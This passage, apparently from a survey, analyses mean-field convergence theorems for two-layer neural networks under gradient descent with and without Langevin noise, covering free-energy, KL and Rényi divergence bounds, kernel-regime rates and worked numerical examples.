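Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found conditions under which the noiseless flow avoids these bad stationary points. They use the fact that a neuron's contribution u h(θ, x) is proportional to its output weight u. One of their two main theorems covers networks with bounded, smooth features and makes the following assumptions:

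- The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output. Any penalty is proportional to |u|, with a bounded, smooth factor that may depend on θ.
- The initial output weights lie in a bounded interval [−r₀, r₀]. Every continuous path from u = −r₀ to u = r₀ must pass through the support of the initial distribution, the region that the neurons occupy. One way to meet this condition is to start all neurons at u = 0, with their inner weights θ spread over the whole parameter space.
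- Two technical conditions hold on the features, one of them about their behaviour at very large θ.

By the theorem, if the distribution pₜ converges in Wasserstein distance W₂, its limit is a global minimiser of the loss. The losses of finite networks then approach the global minimum as width and training time go to infinity, in either order.

The condition on the initialization ensures that there are neurons near every θ, and the continuous flow preserves this property. Suppose the network approaches a distribution that is not optimal. Then for some θ, increasing or decreasing u would lower the loss. The force on u, −(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ h(θ, xᵢ), does not depend on u, so it keeps pushing the neurons near that θ in the direction that lowers the loss, and the network moves away from that distribution.

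The theorem does not prove that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach do not expect non-convergence when the flow stays in a bounded region, but they could not rule it out under interesting assumptions. They describe their results as non-quantitative, and the theorem does not bound the training time or the width. A companion theorem is designed for features like the ReLU, whose contribution to the output quadruples when all of a neuron's parameters double. In the standard parameterisation, however, jumps in the ReLU's gradient prevent them from defining the flow, so they replace each weight by its signed square.

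In their experiments, moderate widths were enough. For a target built from four ReLU neurons in two dimensions, gradient descent failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

### Global convergence with noise

With injected noise, convergence of the flow no longer has to be assumed. Mei and colleagues (2018) assume that each neuron's contribution to the output is bounded and smooth, that labels are bounded, and that the weight decay is positive. Under these assumptions, the solution of the noisy mean-field equation converges weakly to the unique minimiser p* of the free energy from any start with finite free energy. Weak convergence means that averages of bounded continuous functions converge.

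Hu, Ren and colleagues extend the result from squared loss to general smooth convex losses and from Gaussian to more general reference distributions. If the starting distribution has a finite moment of some order above two, they prove that W₂(pₜ, p*) → 0, so the neurons' mean squared size converges too. Both theorems exclude freely trained output weights, which would make the contribution u h(θ, x) unbounded. To cover a trained output layer, Hu, Ren and colleagues pass each u through a smooth, bounded function.

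The proofs start from the free energy F(p) = L(p) + τ KL(p‖p₀). Along the noisy equation,

dF/dt = −∫ ‖∇(Ψ + (τ/2)‖w‖² + τ log p)‖² p dw.

This integral is the dissipation, I(p). It is never negative, so the free energy F cannot rise. Because F also has a lower bound, the total dissipation over all time is finite. The dissipation must therefore become arbitrarily small at some late times, and the neurons' distributions at those times have a limit point where I = 0.

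Noise makes p positive everywhere, so zero dissipation means Ψ + (τ/2)‖w‖² + τ log p is constant over the whole parameter space, not only where there are neurons. This rules out the bad stationary points of the noiseless flow. Rearranging the condition gives the implicit Gibbs formula for p*.

Only one distribution can satisfy it. Suppose that p₁ and p₂ both do, with outputs fᵢ(p₁) and fᵢ(p₂) on example i. Subtracting the two conditions, multiplying by p₁ − p₂ and integrating gives

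(1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ(p₁) − fᵢ(p₂))² + τ[KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)] = 0.

The squares come from the convexity of the loss and the KL terms from the entropy. No term is negative, so all are zero and p₁ = p₂. At τ = 0 the formula would show only that the two networks have the same outputs on the training examples.

It remains to show that the whole path converges, not just a sequence of selected times. Hu, Ren and colleagues consider the set of all limit points of the path. A flow that starts in this set stays in it, so the free energy cannot fall along the flow that starts from the member with the lowest free energy. That member therefore has zero dissipation and must be p*. An inequality that bounds differences in entropy by the Wasserstein distance and a gradient term then shows that the free energy along the path tends to F(p*). Every limit point therefore has the minimal free energy and equals p*.

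### Where the rate is lost

Nothing in this argument bounds the speed of the decrease from below. It shows that I(p) is positive whenever p differs from p*, but an exponential rate would follow from a stronger inequality,

I(p) ≥ c (F(p) − F(p*)) for some constant c > 0.

This would play the same role as the bound ‖∇L‖² ≥ (2Λ/n)L in the kernel regime. Because the total dissipation is finite, the dissipation must be at most (F(p₀) − F(p*))/T at some moment in a run of length T. But the dissipation can be small while the free energy is still high, for instance if the path crosses a long, almost flat stretch.

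A decreasing energy and a unique stationary point do not guarantee exponential decay, as gradient flow on E(x) = x⁴/4 shows. Starting from x = 1, the energy at time t is 1/(4(1 + 2t)²). It falls to a millionth of its starting value at t ≈ 500, and reducing it by another factor of a million takes about a thousand times as long. Later theorems use log-Sobolev inequalities to prove the missing inequality.

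Mei and colleagues (2018) say that their proof suggests a convergence time of e^(O(D)) in general, where D is the number of parameters per neuron. In some examples the time does grow exponentially with D, while in others it stays constant.

They did prove one local rate for the noiseless flow. Suppose that placing all neurons at a single point w* is stationary and that Ψ curves upwards there in every direction. If all neurons start close enough to w*, their mean squared distance from it decays exponentially. The result does not apply to solutions that need several different neurons. Mei and colleagues (2019) also cite a theorem by Javanmard, Mondelli and Montanari that gives exponential convergence to a global optimum for certain networks with bell-shaped features and weights confined to a compact convex domain.

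### The cost of an unknown training time

Finite width matters little for the best loss that a network can reach. Drawing m neurons independently from an optimal distribution raises the expected loss by an amount of order 1/m, and so Mei and colleagues (2018) show that the best finite network comes within a constant times 1/m of the infinite-width optimum. Following the training path is much harder. Up to time T, with step size ε, their bound on the difference in loss between the finite network and the mean-field equation is

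C e^(CT) × (a term of order √(D/m) + √(Dε)),

up to logarithmic factors.

The exponential factor allows for unstable dynamics, in which a small initial difference between two paths grows by a constant factor per unit of time. Mei and colleagues (2018) do not expect to improve the exponential factor in general, because their assumptions permit such dynamics.

With C = 1 and the logarithms and step-size term dropped, the bound requires m to be at least 1,000e^(2T) for D = 10 and an error of 0.1. This is about 22 million neurons for T = 5 and 5 × 10¹¹ for T = 10. The step size must shrink by the same factor, so the number of steps also grows exponentially.

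Their theorem for noisy training at finite width combines this bound with convergence of the limit. For any accuracy η, it requires a per-neuron inverse temperature of at least a constant times D. There is then a time T such that, if m and 1/ε are both at least C₀e^(C₀T)D, from step T/ε to step 10T/ε the mean squared error is within η of the smallest penalised error. This holds with any chosen probability below one. The theorem also sets a mild lower limit on the step size. T does not depend on the width, but it can depend on the data, the temperature, D and η. The theorem gives no formula for T. If T grows exponentially with D, the required width grows doubly exponentially.

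Mei and colleagues (2019) removed D from the width requirement in most cases. They also gave the first such bounds for trained, unbounded output weights, but the dependence on time remained severe:

| Training | Growth of the error bound with time T | Times covered as m grows |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights fixed, with or without noise | e^(KT) | T much smaller than log m |
| All weights trained, no noise | e^(KT³) | T much smaller than (log m)^(1/3) |
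| All weights trained, with noise | exp(e^(KT)√(log m)) | T much smaller than log log m |

The entry (log m)^(1/3) follows from the theorem's formula and is stricter than the paper's remark, which gives log m. The last case is difficult because noise can make individual output weights very large. The bound there still requires m to be much larger than D. Later work has proved bounds that hold for all time, under further assumptions.

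### The noise shifts the limit

In the theorems for noisy gradient descent, training converges to the minimum of the free energy, which is generally not the minimum of the loss. If every residual were zero, the exponential factor in the formula for p* would equal 1, and p* would be the Gaussian initial distribution p₀. But the network's output under p₀ is zero, because positive and negative output weights cancel. The limiting loss is therefore positive unless all labels are zero, even at infinite width and after infinite time.

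Comparing p* with any other distribution q gives an upper bound on this loss:

L(p*) ≤ L(q) + τ KL(q‖p₀).

If some distribution q fits the data exactly and has a KL divergence of 3 from the initial distribution, the limiting loss at τ = 0.01 is at most 0.03. The floor is low when the network can fit the data without moving its neurons' distribution far.

Mei and colleagues (2018) let the weight decay λ differ from the temperature 1/β. Their theorem as printed bounds the error at p* by the best error of any network plus a term of order D/β. The supporting lemma, however, proves only a weaker bound, with the best penalised error in place of the best error. Lowering the temperature at fixed weight decay therefore need not remove the whole gap between the error at p* and the best error of any network.

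Hu, Ren and colleagues lower both together and prove that the loss at p* then tends to its smallest possible value. They give no rate for this limit either, and the time needed to reach p* may grow as the noise decreases.

### An exponential rate for weakly interacting neurons

Hu, Ren and colleagues do obtain an exponential rate in one case, from a theorem by Eberle, Guillin and Zimmer. Let ρ measure how strongly the force on one neuron changes when the distribution of the others moves. Two solutions pₜ and qₜ of the noisy equation then satisfy

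W₁(pₜ, qₜ) ≤ C e^(−(γ−ρ)t) W₁(p₀, q₀),

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance based on average instead of squared distance, and q₀ is the second solution's start. The rate γ increases with the noise and with the strength of the pull towards the origin. Taking p* as one of the solutions gives exponential convergence whenever γ > ρ. The authors acknowledge that this requires either weak interaction or an over-regularised problem.

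A toy network, worked out for illustration, shows how restrictive the condition can be. Let each neuron be a single number, let the output f be the neurons' average, and let there be one label y, so that L = ½(f − y)². Each neuron follows

dw = −(f − y) dt − τw dt + √(2τ) dB.

If f were held fixed, two copies of a neuron with the same noise would approach each other at rate τ, so γ = τ. The force changes one-for-one with the average, so ρ = 1, and the bound gives convergence only for τ > 1. At these temperatures the average settles at y/(1 + τ), which is less than half the label, so more than a quarter of the initial loss remains when training starts from zero output.

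The toy network converges exponentially at every positive τ. Its average approaches the limit at rate 1 + τ, and the neurons' deviations from the average decay at rate τ. The general bound treats all interaction as harmful, but in this example interaction makes the average converge faster. A useful rate at low noise therefore requires a proof that uses the convexity of the loss.

### The kernel limit on bounded time intervals

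A large output scaling α makes the noiseless mean-field equation easier to analyse. Mei and colleagues (2019) measure time in units of 1/α², the order of the fitting time, and compare the residuals rₜ with the residuals r*ₜ of the linearised model. The norm is the root mean square over the data distribution. With fixed output weights, they prove

‖rₜ − r*ₜ‖ ≤ K √κ B D^(3/2) t²/α,

where κ bounds higher derivatives of the interaction between neurons and B bounds the initial loss. Training the output weights adds a factor (1 + √B t/α)³.

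On any fixed time interval, the difference vanishes as α goes to infinity. If the initial kernel has no zero eigenvalue and the average initial output weight is at most of order 1/α, the loss also goes to zero when α goes to infinity first and then time does. The bound does not justify the reverse order, because it grows like t² at fixed α. For D = 100 and α = 1,000,000, with the other constants set to 1, the bound is 0.1 at t = 10 and reaches 1 at about t = 32.

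Even the linearised model may not converge exponentially, because the theorem allows data distributions with infinitely many inputs. The kernel then typically has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero, and the corresponding parts of the error decay arbitrarily slowly. For a finite training set with positive Λ, the linearised model's error does decay exponentially, but the theorem shows the same for the network only over bounded times and without noise or weight decay.

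## Linear convergence when the distribution of neurons stays near its start

The kernel comparison of Mei and colleagues (2019) holds only over bounded times and does not cover noise or weight decay. Chen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2020) removed both restrictions for infinitely wide two-layer networks with a large output scaling α.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020) describe the result as the first convergence rate for noisy gradient descent on neural networks. Hu, Ren and colleagues had already given a rate in 2019, but only for weakly interacting neurons or very strong regularisation.

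### The assumptions and the theorem

The theorem concerns the limiting equation for the distribution pₜ of neurons, with all weights trained. It makes four assumptions:

- Every input has length at most 1.
- The feature has the form h(θ, x) = φ(θ·x). The function φ, its first three derivatives and the derivative of zφ′(z) all lie between −G and G. The logistic sigmoid satisfies this with G = 1, and tanh with G = 2.
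- The neurons start from the standard Gaussian p₀ in d + 1 dimensions, d for θ and one for u. Noise and weight decay have the same strength τ.
- The matrix H at the start, H(p₀), has a positive smallest eigenvalue Λ.

The last assumption holds for inputs of length 1 if no two are parallel. The earlier version of the paper also allows activations that grow linearly, such as a smoothed ReLU, and Gaussian initializations with other variances.

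Chen and colleagues define the loss without the factor ½, as L = ‖r‖²/n, and the formulas for their theorem keep that convention. Two constants depend on the activation and the dimension:

A₁ = 2G(d + 1) + 4G√(d + 1),

A₂ = 16G√(d + 1) + 4G.

A third constant, R, is the distance that the distribution of neurons may move before the proof loses control of the kernel. If

α ≥ 8 √(A₂²L(p₀) + A₁²τ) · n/(ΛR),

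then for every t ≥ 0

L(pₜ) ≤ 2 exp(−2α²(Λ/n)t) L(p₀) + 2A₁²τ²n²/(α²Λ²),

KL(pₜ‖p₀) ≤ 4(A₂²L(p₀) + A₁²τ) n²/(α²Λ²).

For labels of ±1 the initial loss L(p₀) equals 1, because the network's output under p₀ is zero.

Restoring the factor ½ and defining τ and t accordingly gives an exponential rate of α²Λ/n and a floor of 4A₁²τ²n²/(α²Λ²). This rate is the same as the noiseless rate for a kernel whose smallest eigenvalue stays above Λ/2. The noise therefore leaves the rate unchanged and enters the loss bound only through the floor.

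### A neighbourhood in which the kernel stays positive

The proof first bounds how much H can differ between the initial distribution p₀ and a distribution p at Wasserstein distance W = W₂(p, p₀) from it. If no entry of an n × n matrix changes by more than ε, no eigenvalue changes by more than nε. The smallest eigenvalue of H therefore stays at least Λ/2 as long as each entry changes by at most Λ/(2n).

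Each entry of H has two parts. Training the output weights contributes the average of h(θ, xᵢ)h(θ, xₖ), which is bounded and smooth and changes by at most 2G²W. Training the inner weights contributes the average of u²∇h(θ, xᵢ)·∇h(θ, xₖ), where the factor u² has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues handle it by choosing a cutoff r and treating neurons with |u| > r at the start separately. These neurons are rare under a Gaussian, and the second part changes by at most

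G²W(√(8d + 10) + 2r²) + G²e^(−r²/4).

A larger cutoff shrinks the last term but raises the first. Taking r² = 4 log(8G²n/Λ) makes the last term Λ/(8n), and the whole change stays within the allowance if W is at most

R = (Λ/n) / (8G²[√(8d + 10) + 8 log(8G²n/Λ)]).

The bound on the rare neurons contains a minor error. The last integral in its proof is four times the printed value, and the printed inequality fails for small cutoffs. The inequality is true for every cutoff r above 2.5, which includes the one used here whenever n is at least 2, so the theorem still holds.

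### The inequality for the loss

While W₂(pₜ, p₀) ≤ R, the data term pulls the loss down at a guaranteed rate. Weight decay and diffusion can work against it. On the per-neuron clock, the output on example i follows

dfᵢ/dt = −(2α²/n)(Hr)ᵢ − ατ E[I(θ, u, xᵢ)],

where the average runs over the neurons in pₜ and

I = u h + u θ·∇h − u Δh.

The first two terms of I come from weight decay, which shrinks u and θ. The third comes from diffusion, which spreads each neuron over nearby values of θ and so smooths the feature it computes. While the distribution of neurons stays within distance R of its start, the average of I is at most A₁ in absolute value, so the regulariser can change each output at a rate of at most A₁ατ.

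Differentiating L = ‖r‖²/n and using the eigenvalue bound Λ/2 gives

dL/dt ≤ −2α²(Λ/n)L + 2A₁ατ√L.

The second term contains √L, not a constant, because a given change in the outputs alters the squared loss in proportion to the size of the residuals. Dividing by 2√L turns this into a linear inequality for the root of the loss:

d√L/dt ≤ −α²(Λ/n)√L + A₁ατ.

Its solution satisfies

√L(pₜ) ≤ exp(−α²(Λ/n)t) √L(p₀) + A₁τn/(αΛ).

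Squaring both sides and using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² gives the theorem's loss bound, including its two factors of 2.

### Two bounds on the KL divergence

Everything so far depends on the distribution staying within distance R of its starting point, p₀. To show that it does, Chen and colleagues track the KL divergence KL(pₜ‖p₀). Noise and weight decay alone would drive any distribution back to p₀, so they can only lower this divergence. Only the data term can raise it, at a rate that involves the same average of I as before.

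The constant A₁ would be too crude for this step. Under p₀ the average of I is exactly zero, since u is symmetric around zero and independent of θ. Near p₀ it must therefore be small, and Chen and colleagues bound it by A₂√KL. This gives

dKL/dt ≤ 2A₂α√L √KL, and so d√KL/dt ≤ A₂α√L.

The divergence can grow only as fast as the remaining error allows. Inserting the loss bound and integrating yields the first KL bound:

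KL(pₜ‖p₀) ≤ 2A₂²(n²/Λ²)[L(p₀)/α² + A₁²τ²t²].

The first term in the brackets comes from fitting the data. The second arises because the loss bound levels off at a positive value, so its integral keeps growing. The bound containing these two terms therefore grows without limit over time.

A second bound comes from the free energy L + τKL, which can never rise during training. For any times t ≥ t₀,

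KL(pₜ‖p₀) ≤ KL(p_t₀‖p₀) + L(p_t₀)/τ.

Applied from the start of training, this bound is L(p₀)/τ, which is 10 for an initial loss of 1 and τ = 0.1. That is too large to confine the distribution to a small ball. The bound is much tighter when applied from a time t₀ after the network has fitted the data, because L(p_t₀) is then tiny.

Chen and colleagues therefore use the first bound up to the time

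t₀ = √L(p₀)/(A₁ατ)

and the free energy afterwards. At t₀ the growing term has only just caught up with the constant one, so the KL divergence is at most 4A₂²L(p₀)n²/(α²Λ²). The loss is at most 4A₁²τ²n²/(α²Λ²), and dividing it by τ gives the other half of the theorem's KL bound. Neither half depends on t.

This bound increases with τ, which seems wrong because τ penalises the quantity being bounded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the simpler bound L(p₀)/τ decreases with τ. They prefer their bound because it shrinks like 1/α², which matters more when α is large.

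### Closing the argument

Talagrand's inequality converts the KL bound into a distance. For a standard Gaussian p₀ and any distribution p, it implies

W₂(p, p₀) ≤ 2√KL(p‖p₀).

The condition on α makes the right-hand side at most R/2.

The argument assumes that the distance is at most R and proves that it is at most R/2. This is not circular, because the distance starts at zero and changes continuously. If it ever exceeded R, there would be a first time at which it reached R. Until then, all the bounds would hold and keep the distance at or below R/2, so by continuity it could not equal R at that time. The distance therefore never reaches R, and the loss and KL bounds hold at all times.

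Du and colleagues used the same kind of argument for noiseless training, with the distance travelled by each weight vector in place of W₂.

### Neurons that wander within a nearly fixed distribution

Noise with matching weight decay can move every neuron and still leave the Gaussian p₀ unchanged. The Wasserstein distance between distributions does not depend on which neuron has which parameters. If two neurons exchange parameters, both may move a long way, but H is unchanged and the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is zero.

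With d = 9, each neuron has ten parameters, and after a long time noise and weight decay move it a typical distance of √20, or about 4.5, from its starting point. In the numerical example below, R/2 is about 0.00006, so each neuron moves about 70,000 times as far as the distribution.

The balance depends on noise and decay having matching strengths. A reviewer of Chen and colleagues asked whether the results would hold if the two had separate coefficients. Without the data term, noise of strength τ and decay of strength γ lead to a Gaussian with variance τ/γ per parameter. If γ = 2τ, its Wasserstein distance from the standard Gaussian in ten dimensions is about 0.93, thousands of times R = 0.000126. To keep the distance within R, γ and τ must agree to within about 0.008%.

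The proof therefore relies on a match between initialisation, noise and weight decay that ordinary training would satisfy only by coincidence. Slightly mismatched networks may still train, since the kernel may be just as well conditioned under the other Gaussian. One can also restore the match by starting the neurons with variance τ/γ.

### Where the floor comes from

Early in training the data term dominates. As the residuals shrink it weakens, while the regulariser's push on the outputs need not. In the bound, the two balance where

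α²(Λ/n)√L = A₁ατ.

The root of the loss at this point is proportional to τ, so the loss is proportional to τ².

In the quadratic valley and the linear model without weight decay, random fluctuations produced a floor proportional to the temperature. At infinite width, only a systematic shift of the outputs away from the labels remains, and squaring a shift of size τ gives a floor of size τ². Weight decay and diffusion both contribute to this shift, but the theorem cannot separate their contributions because one coefficient controls both.

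The true floor is probably much lower than the theorem's. In the linear model with matching weight decay, the shift of each residual is proportional to nτ/α², so the corresponding loss falls like τ²/α⁴ when α is large, not like τ²/α². The lemmas of Chen and colleagues are strong enough to recover this. Once the KL bound holds for all time, A₂√KL can replace A₁ in the inequality for the loss. Writing K for the theorem's bound on the KL divergence, the floor becomes

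2A₂²Kτ²n²/(α²Λ²).

K itself shrinks like 1/α², so this floor is of order τ²/α⁴. Chen and colleagues do not state this refinement, but it follows in a few lines from their proof.

### The constants in a small example

This example uses G = 1, d = 9, Λ/n = 0.05, τ = 0.1 and labels of ±1. These values are generous because Λ/n = 0.05 allows at most 40 training examples, since Λ and each diagonal entry of H are at most 2G².

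| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| A₁ | 32.6 |
| A₂ | 54.6 |
| R | 1.26 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Smallest α the theorem allows | 7.1 × 10⁷ |
| Floor in the loss bound at that α | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Refined floor of order τ²/α⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |

If α = √m, as in the usual kernel scaling, an α of 7 × 10⁷ corresponds to about 5 × 10¹⁵ neurons. For 1,000 examples with Λ = 1 and the other values unchanged, the required α rises to about 3 × 10¹¹.

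The tiny floor is no accident of these numbers. The condition on α implies

α² ≥ 64A₁²τn²/(Λ²R²).

Substituting this into the floor gives

2A₁²τ²n²/(α²Λ²) ≤ τR²/32.

In the example, the right-hand side is 5 × 10⁻¹¹. For any data set with at least two examples, R is below 0.006, so the floor is below about 10⁻⁶τ. If a network satisfies the theorem's condition, the floor from this source is too low to matter in practice.

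Conversely, the formula cannot explain a floor seen in an experiment. In the example, it would give a loss of 0.01 at α ≈ 920, but Chen and colleagues prove it only for α at least some 76,000 times larger. The plateaus that Tsipory and colleagues measured are also of a different kind, because they scale with the temperature 1/β, as fluctuations in a finite network do.

The noise also has little effect on the requirement. Raising τ from 0.1 to 10 only doubles the smallest allowed α, to about 1.5 × 10⁸, because the term A₂²L(p₀) makes up 97% of the sum under the root at τ = 0.1.

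The exponential rate in the example is 5 × 10¹⁴ per unit of time on the per-neuron clock, and the loss bound falls to its floor within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ units. The noise takes about 1/τ = 10 units to replace the neurons' starting positions. The network therefore fits the data long before the noise moves any neuron appreciably, so the new proof matters mainly for what happens afterwards.

Reaching that later phase on a computer would take an enormous number of steps. Discrete steps are stable only if their size η is below n/(α²λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. In the example this limit is at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so covering ten units of time takes at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ steps.

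### How the rate compares with the asymptotic theorems

The global-convergence theorems of 2018 and 2019 for noisy training describe a harder regime and reach a weaker conclusion about speed.

| | Asymptotic theorems with noise | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output scaling | α = 1 | α above a threshold of order (n/Λ)², up to logarithms |
| Conclusion | pₜ converges to the minimiser p* of the free energy | the loss stays below an exponentially falling bound with a floor |
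| Rate | none in general | 2α²Λ/n |
| Condition on the data | none on the kernel | Λ > 0 |
| Output weights | fixed, or passed through a bounded function | trained freely |
| Kernel | may change during training | stays close to its initial value |

The asymptotic theorems identify the distribution at which training ends, p*. Chen and colleagues show that the loss becomes small and that the distribution stays near p₀, but not that pₜ converges to p* or any other limit. For large α the two results are nearly equivalent, because a small movement of the distribution is then enough to fit the labels, and the minimum of the free energy is itself close to zero.

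A change of units makes the role of α plainer. Write the output as f = αg, where g is the output of the same network at α = 1. Then

L + τKL = α²[(1/n)‖g − y/α‖² + (τ/α²)KL].

The expression in brackets is the free energy of a mean-field network with labels y/α and temperature τ/α². The network scaled by α trains identically to this one, but α² times faster. The example with α = 7 × 10⁷ is therefore equivalent to a mean-field network with labels of size 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and a per-neuron temperature of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The noise is tiny relative to the gradient from the data, although Chen and colleagues say that their framework allows large gradient noise.

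The theorem therefore does not explain how a mean-field network with labels of ordinary size would converge. Such a network has to move its distribution a substantial distance, which is what learning features amounts to. In the regime of Chen and colleagues, the entries of H remain within order 1/α of their initial values at all times, up to logarithmic factors and powers of n/Λ. Individual neurons' features change, but the collection of features available to the network stays as it was at random initialisation. Chen and colleagues describe this as kernel-like behaviour. They also prove that the outputs on the training examples stay close to those of noiseless kernel training for all time, with a mean squared difference of order 1/α², whereas the corresponding bound of Mei and colleagues (2019) grows like t².

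Unlike earlier general convergence theorems for noisy training, this theorem covers networks whose output weights are trained and unbounded. However, its link to an actual algorithm is less rigorous. Mei and colleagues (2019) derive the limiting equation for trained output weights by assuming that those weights start in a bounded interval, which Gaussian draws do not satisfy. Chen and colleagues state the link between their algorithm and the equation only informally.

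Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022) later used log-Sobolev inequalities to prove an exponential rate at α = 1, in a different paper with the same main title, *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Their theorem holds even when the kernel changes, but its rate depends on the log-Sobolev constants, which depend on the regulariser.

### The generalisation bound

Chen and colleagues also bound the error on new data for the minimiser p* of the free energy. Suppose that the labels are ±1 and that some distribution q, used in a network with α = 1, produces them exactly. Let D be the chi-squared divergence of q from p₀, the integral of (q/p₀ − 1)²p₀. At scaling α ≥ 1, the mixture (1 − 1/α)p₀ + q/α gives the same outputs as q does at α = 1, and its KL divergence from p₀ is at most D/α². The same limit therefore applies to p*. A network so close to its start can fit few random patterns, and this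 makes up for the larger output scaling, so that α cancels from the main term. For α ≥ √(nτ) and α ≥ √(2D), their lemmas give a misclassification rate of at most

(8G + 1)√(D/n) + 6√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With G = D = 1, the first term falls below 0.1 only for more than 8,100 examples. The bound is informative only if D stays small as n grows. Random labels do not meet this condition, although the training theorem covers them. A companion bound for α of constant order needs only a finite KL divergence of q from p₀, a weaker condition, so networks at small α may be able to learn more functions. Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison is not rigorous, since their results give no limit on what networks at large α can learn.

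### The reviewers' doubts about α and width

The size of α was also the main technical concern in the public reviews of Chen and colleagues' paper. One reviewer observed that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel can shrink like n^(−1/2) as examples are added. The reviewer therefore estimated that α must be at least about √τ · n^(2/3), and doubted that this condition could ever allow the mean-field case α = 1. In fact α must grow faster, like n³ up to logarithmic factors, because n/Λ and R each contribute a factor of n^(3/2). If Λ stays constant, α must grow like n², again up to logarithmic factors.

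The same reviewer found it strange that the KL bound contains n²/Λ² and so seems to grow with the number of examples, n. The bound does grow with n at fixed α, but α has to grow too, and any α that satisfies the condition keeps the KL divergence below R²/16, which shrinks as n increases. The reviewer accepted the reply that α is polynomial in n, d and the regularisation strength, and raised the score to 6.

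Another reviewer asked how the scaling factor affects the kernel and the theorem, and noted that convergence does not seem guaranteed for small α. According to the meta-review of Chen and colleagues, the reply addressed this point well. The reviewers' overall verdicts ranged from reject to accept. The replies make clear how to read the theorem, but they do not extend it to α = 1.

A third reviewer pointed out that the theorem gives no bound on the number of neurons. Chen and colleagues write that approximation results from 2018 would easily extend their theorem to discrete steps. Those results also cover finite width, but their error grows exponentially with time, so they could not preserve a guarantee for all time. Newer approximation bounds hold uniformly in time, but Tsipory and colleagues point out that the constants in those bounds depend on the problem and may depend on α, which is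 enormous in this theorem. A useful finite-width version therefore does not seem to follow directly.

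## Linear convergence at finite width, with noise as part of the proof

In October 2026, Tsipory and colleagues proved linear convergence directly for finite networks with any fixed number of layers. In their proof, noise and weight decay limit how far the distribution of neurons can move. Chen and colleagues instead used a large output scaling α to keep the distribution near its start, and their proof holds despite the noise.

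### The networks and the assumptions

The weights w of the whole network follow Langevin dynamics with the plain gradient:

dw = −∇L dt − (1/β)V⁻¹w dt + √(2/β) dB.

The matrix V is the covariance of the Gaussian starting distribution p₀. The middle term is weight decay, with its strength set so that the stationary distribution p∞ is proportional to p₀ exp(−βL).

A network with one hidden layer has the form

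f(x) = s₂ Σⱼ uⱼ φ(s₁ θⱼ·x),

with fixed scales s₁ and s₂ and an activation function φ. The standard parameterisation, the usual choice in practice, sets both scales to 1 and gives θⱼ a variance of order 1/d per weight and uⱼ a variance of 1/m, where d is the input dimension. The NTK parameterisation gives all weights a constant variance and uses s₁ = 1/√d and s₂ = 1/√m. The number κ measures the typical size of the output at the start. It equals 1 in both cases.

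The theorem assumes the following:

- The activation satisfies φ(0) = 0, and φ and its first two derivatives are bounded. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU does not.
- All inputs have the same squared length, proportional to d. Labels are bounded and otherwise arbitrary.
- The n × n matrix of averages E[φ(s₁θ·xᵢ)φ(s₁θ·xₖ)] over a random first-layer neuron has a smallest eigenvalue λ₁ > 0. For random inputs on a sphere, with n at most polynomial in d, λ₁ stays above a positive constant with high probability.

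The network has a single output and no bias terms.

### A limit on how far training moves the distribution

The proof extends a bound that Harel and colleagues published in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*. Their argument starts from a general fact about Markov processes, whose next state depends only on the present one. If two distributions evolve under the same random rule, the rule cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence between them cannot grow. A copy that starts in p∞ stays there, and therefore

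KL(pₜ‖p∞) ≤ KL(p₀‖p∞).

When p∞ is uniform, this is the second law of thermodynamics: entropy never falls. For the Gibbs distribution p∞ = p₀ exp(−βL)/Z, the inequality reads

KL(pₜ‖p₀) + βE[L(wₜ)] + log Z ≤ βE[L(w₀)] + log Z.

The normalising constant Z, usually the hard part of such calculations, cancels. This leaves

KL(pₜ‖p₀) ≤ βE[L(w₀)] − βE[L(wₜ)] ≤ βE[L(w₀)].

The bound holds at every time and for any number of weights. It does not require the process to come near p∞, and more noise makes it tighter.

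Chen and colleagues' proof contains a similar bound, the free-energy bound KL ≤ L(p₀)/τ for a single neuron. For m independent neurons the divergences add, so the bound becomes m · L(p₀)/τ, which equals βL(p₀) because β = m/τ.

### Events that start rare stay rare

A bound on the KL divergence already limits how likely an unusual event can become. If an event has probability δ under p₀, its probability at time t is at most

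(KL(pₜ‖p₀) + log 2)/log(1/δ).

This decreases only slowly with δ, and it does not control the average of an unbounded quantity such as the loss. Tsipory and colleagues therefore replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences that give more weight to places where pₜ greatly exceeds p₀. For any non-negative function ψ of the weights and any exponent k > 1, they obtain

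E[ψ(wₜ)] ≤ (E[exp(2βL(w₀)/(k−1))])^((k−1)/(2k)) · (E[ψ(w₀)^k])^(1/k).

They state it in terms of the Rényi order, k/(k−1). The right-hand side depends only on the start of training, so we don't need to know the path.

The proof starts from the second law, which also holds for Rényi divergences and so bounds the ratio pₜ/p∞. The Gibbs formula gives the ratio p∞/p₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines the two into a bound on pₜ/p₀, and Z cancels again. Hölder's inequality then turns an average over pₜ into an average over p₀.

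The exponent k has to be large. The initial outputs have Gaussian-like tails, and the average of exp(2βL(w₀)/(k−1)) is infinite unless k exceeds a multiple of β. This is why the activation in the last hidden layer must be bounded. For a tanh network with κ = 1 and labels ±1, a short calculation with k = 4β + 1 bounds the first factor by 1.53. An event B of initial probability δ then satisfies

P(wₜ ∈ B) ≤ 1.53 δ^(1/(4β+1)).

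At β = 1,000 this is the 4,001st root of δ. An event with δ = e^(−40,010) has probability at most 0.00007 at any later time, whereas the KL argument gives only 0.025. For an event that starts with a chance of one in a hundred million, the root is 0.995 and the bound is useless, so the event must be exponentially rare for the bound to help.

Gaussian output weights make the loss at the start unbounded, so the proof cannot use a simpler inequality of Harel and colleagues. That inequality applies when the initial loss never exceeds some value M, and under it no probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(βM).

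### A kernel bound that survives the root

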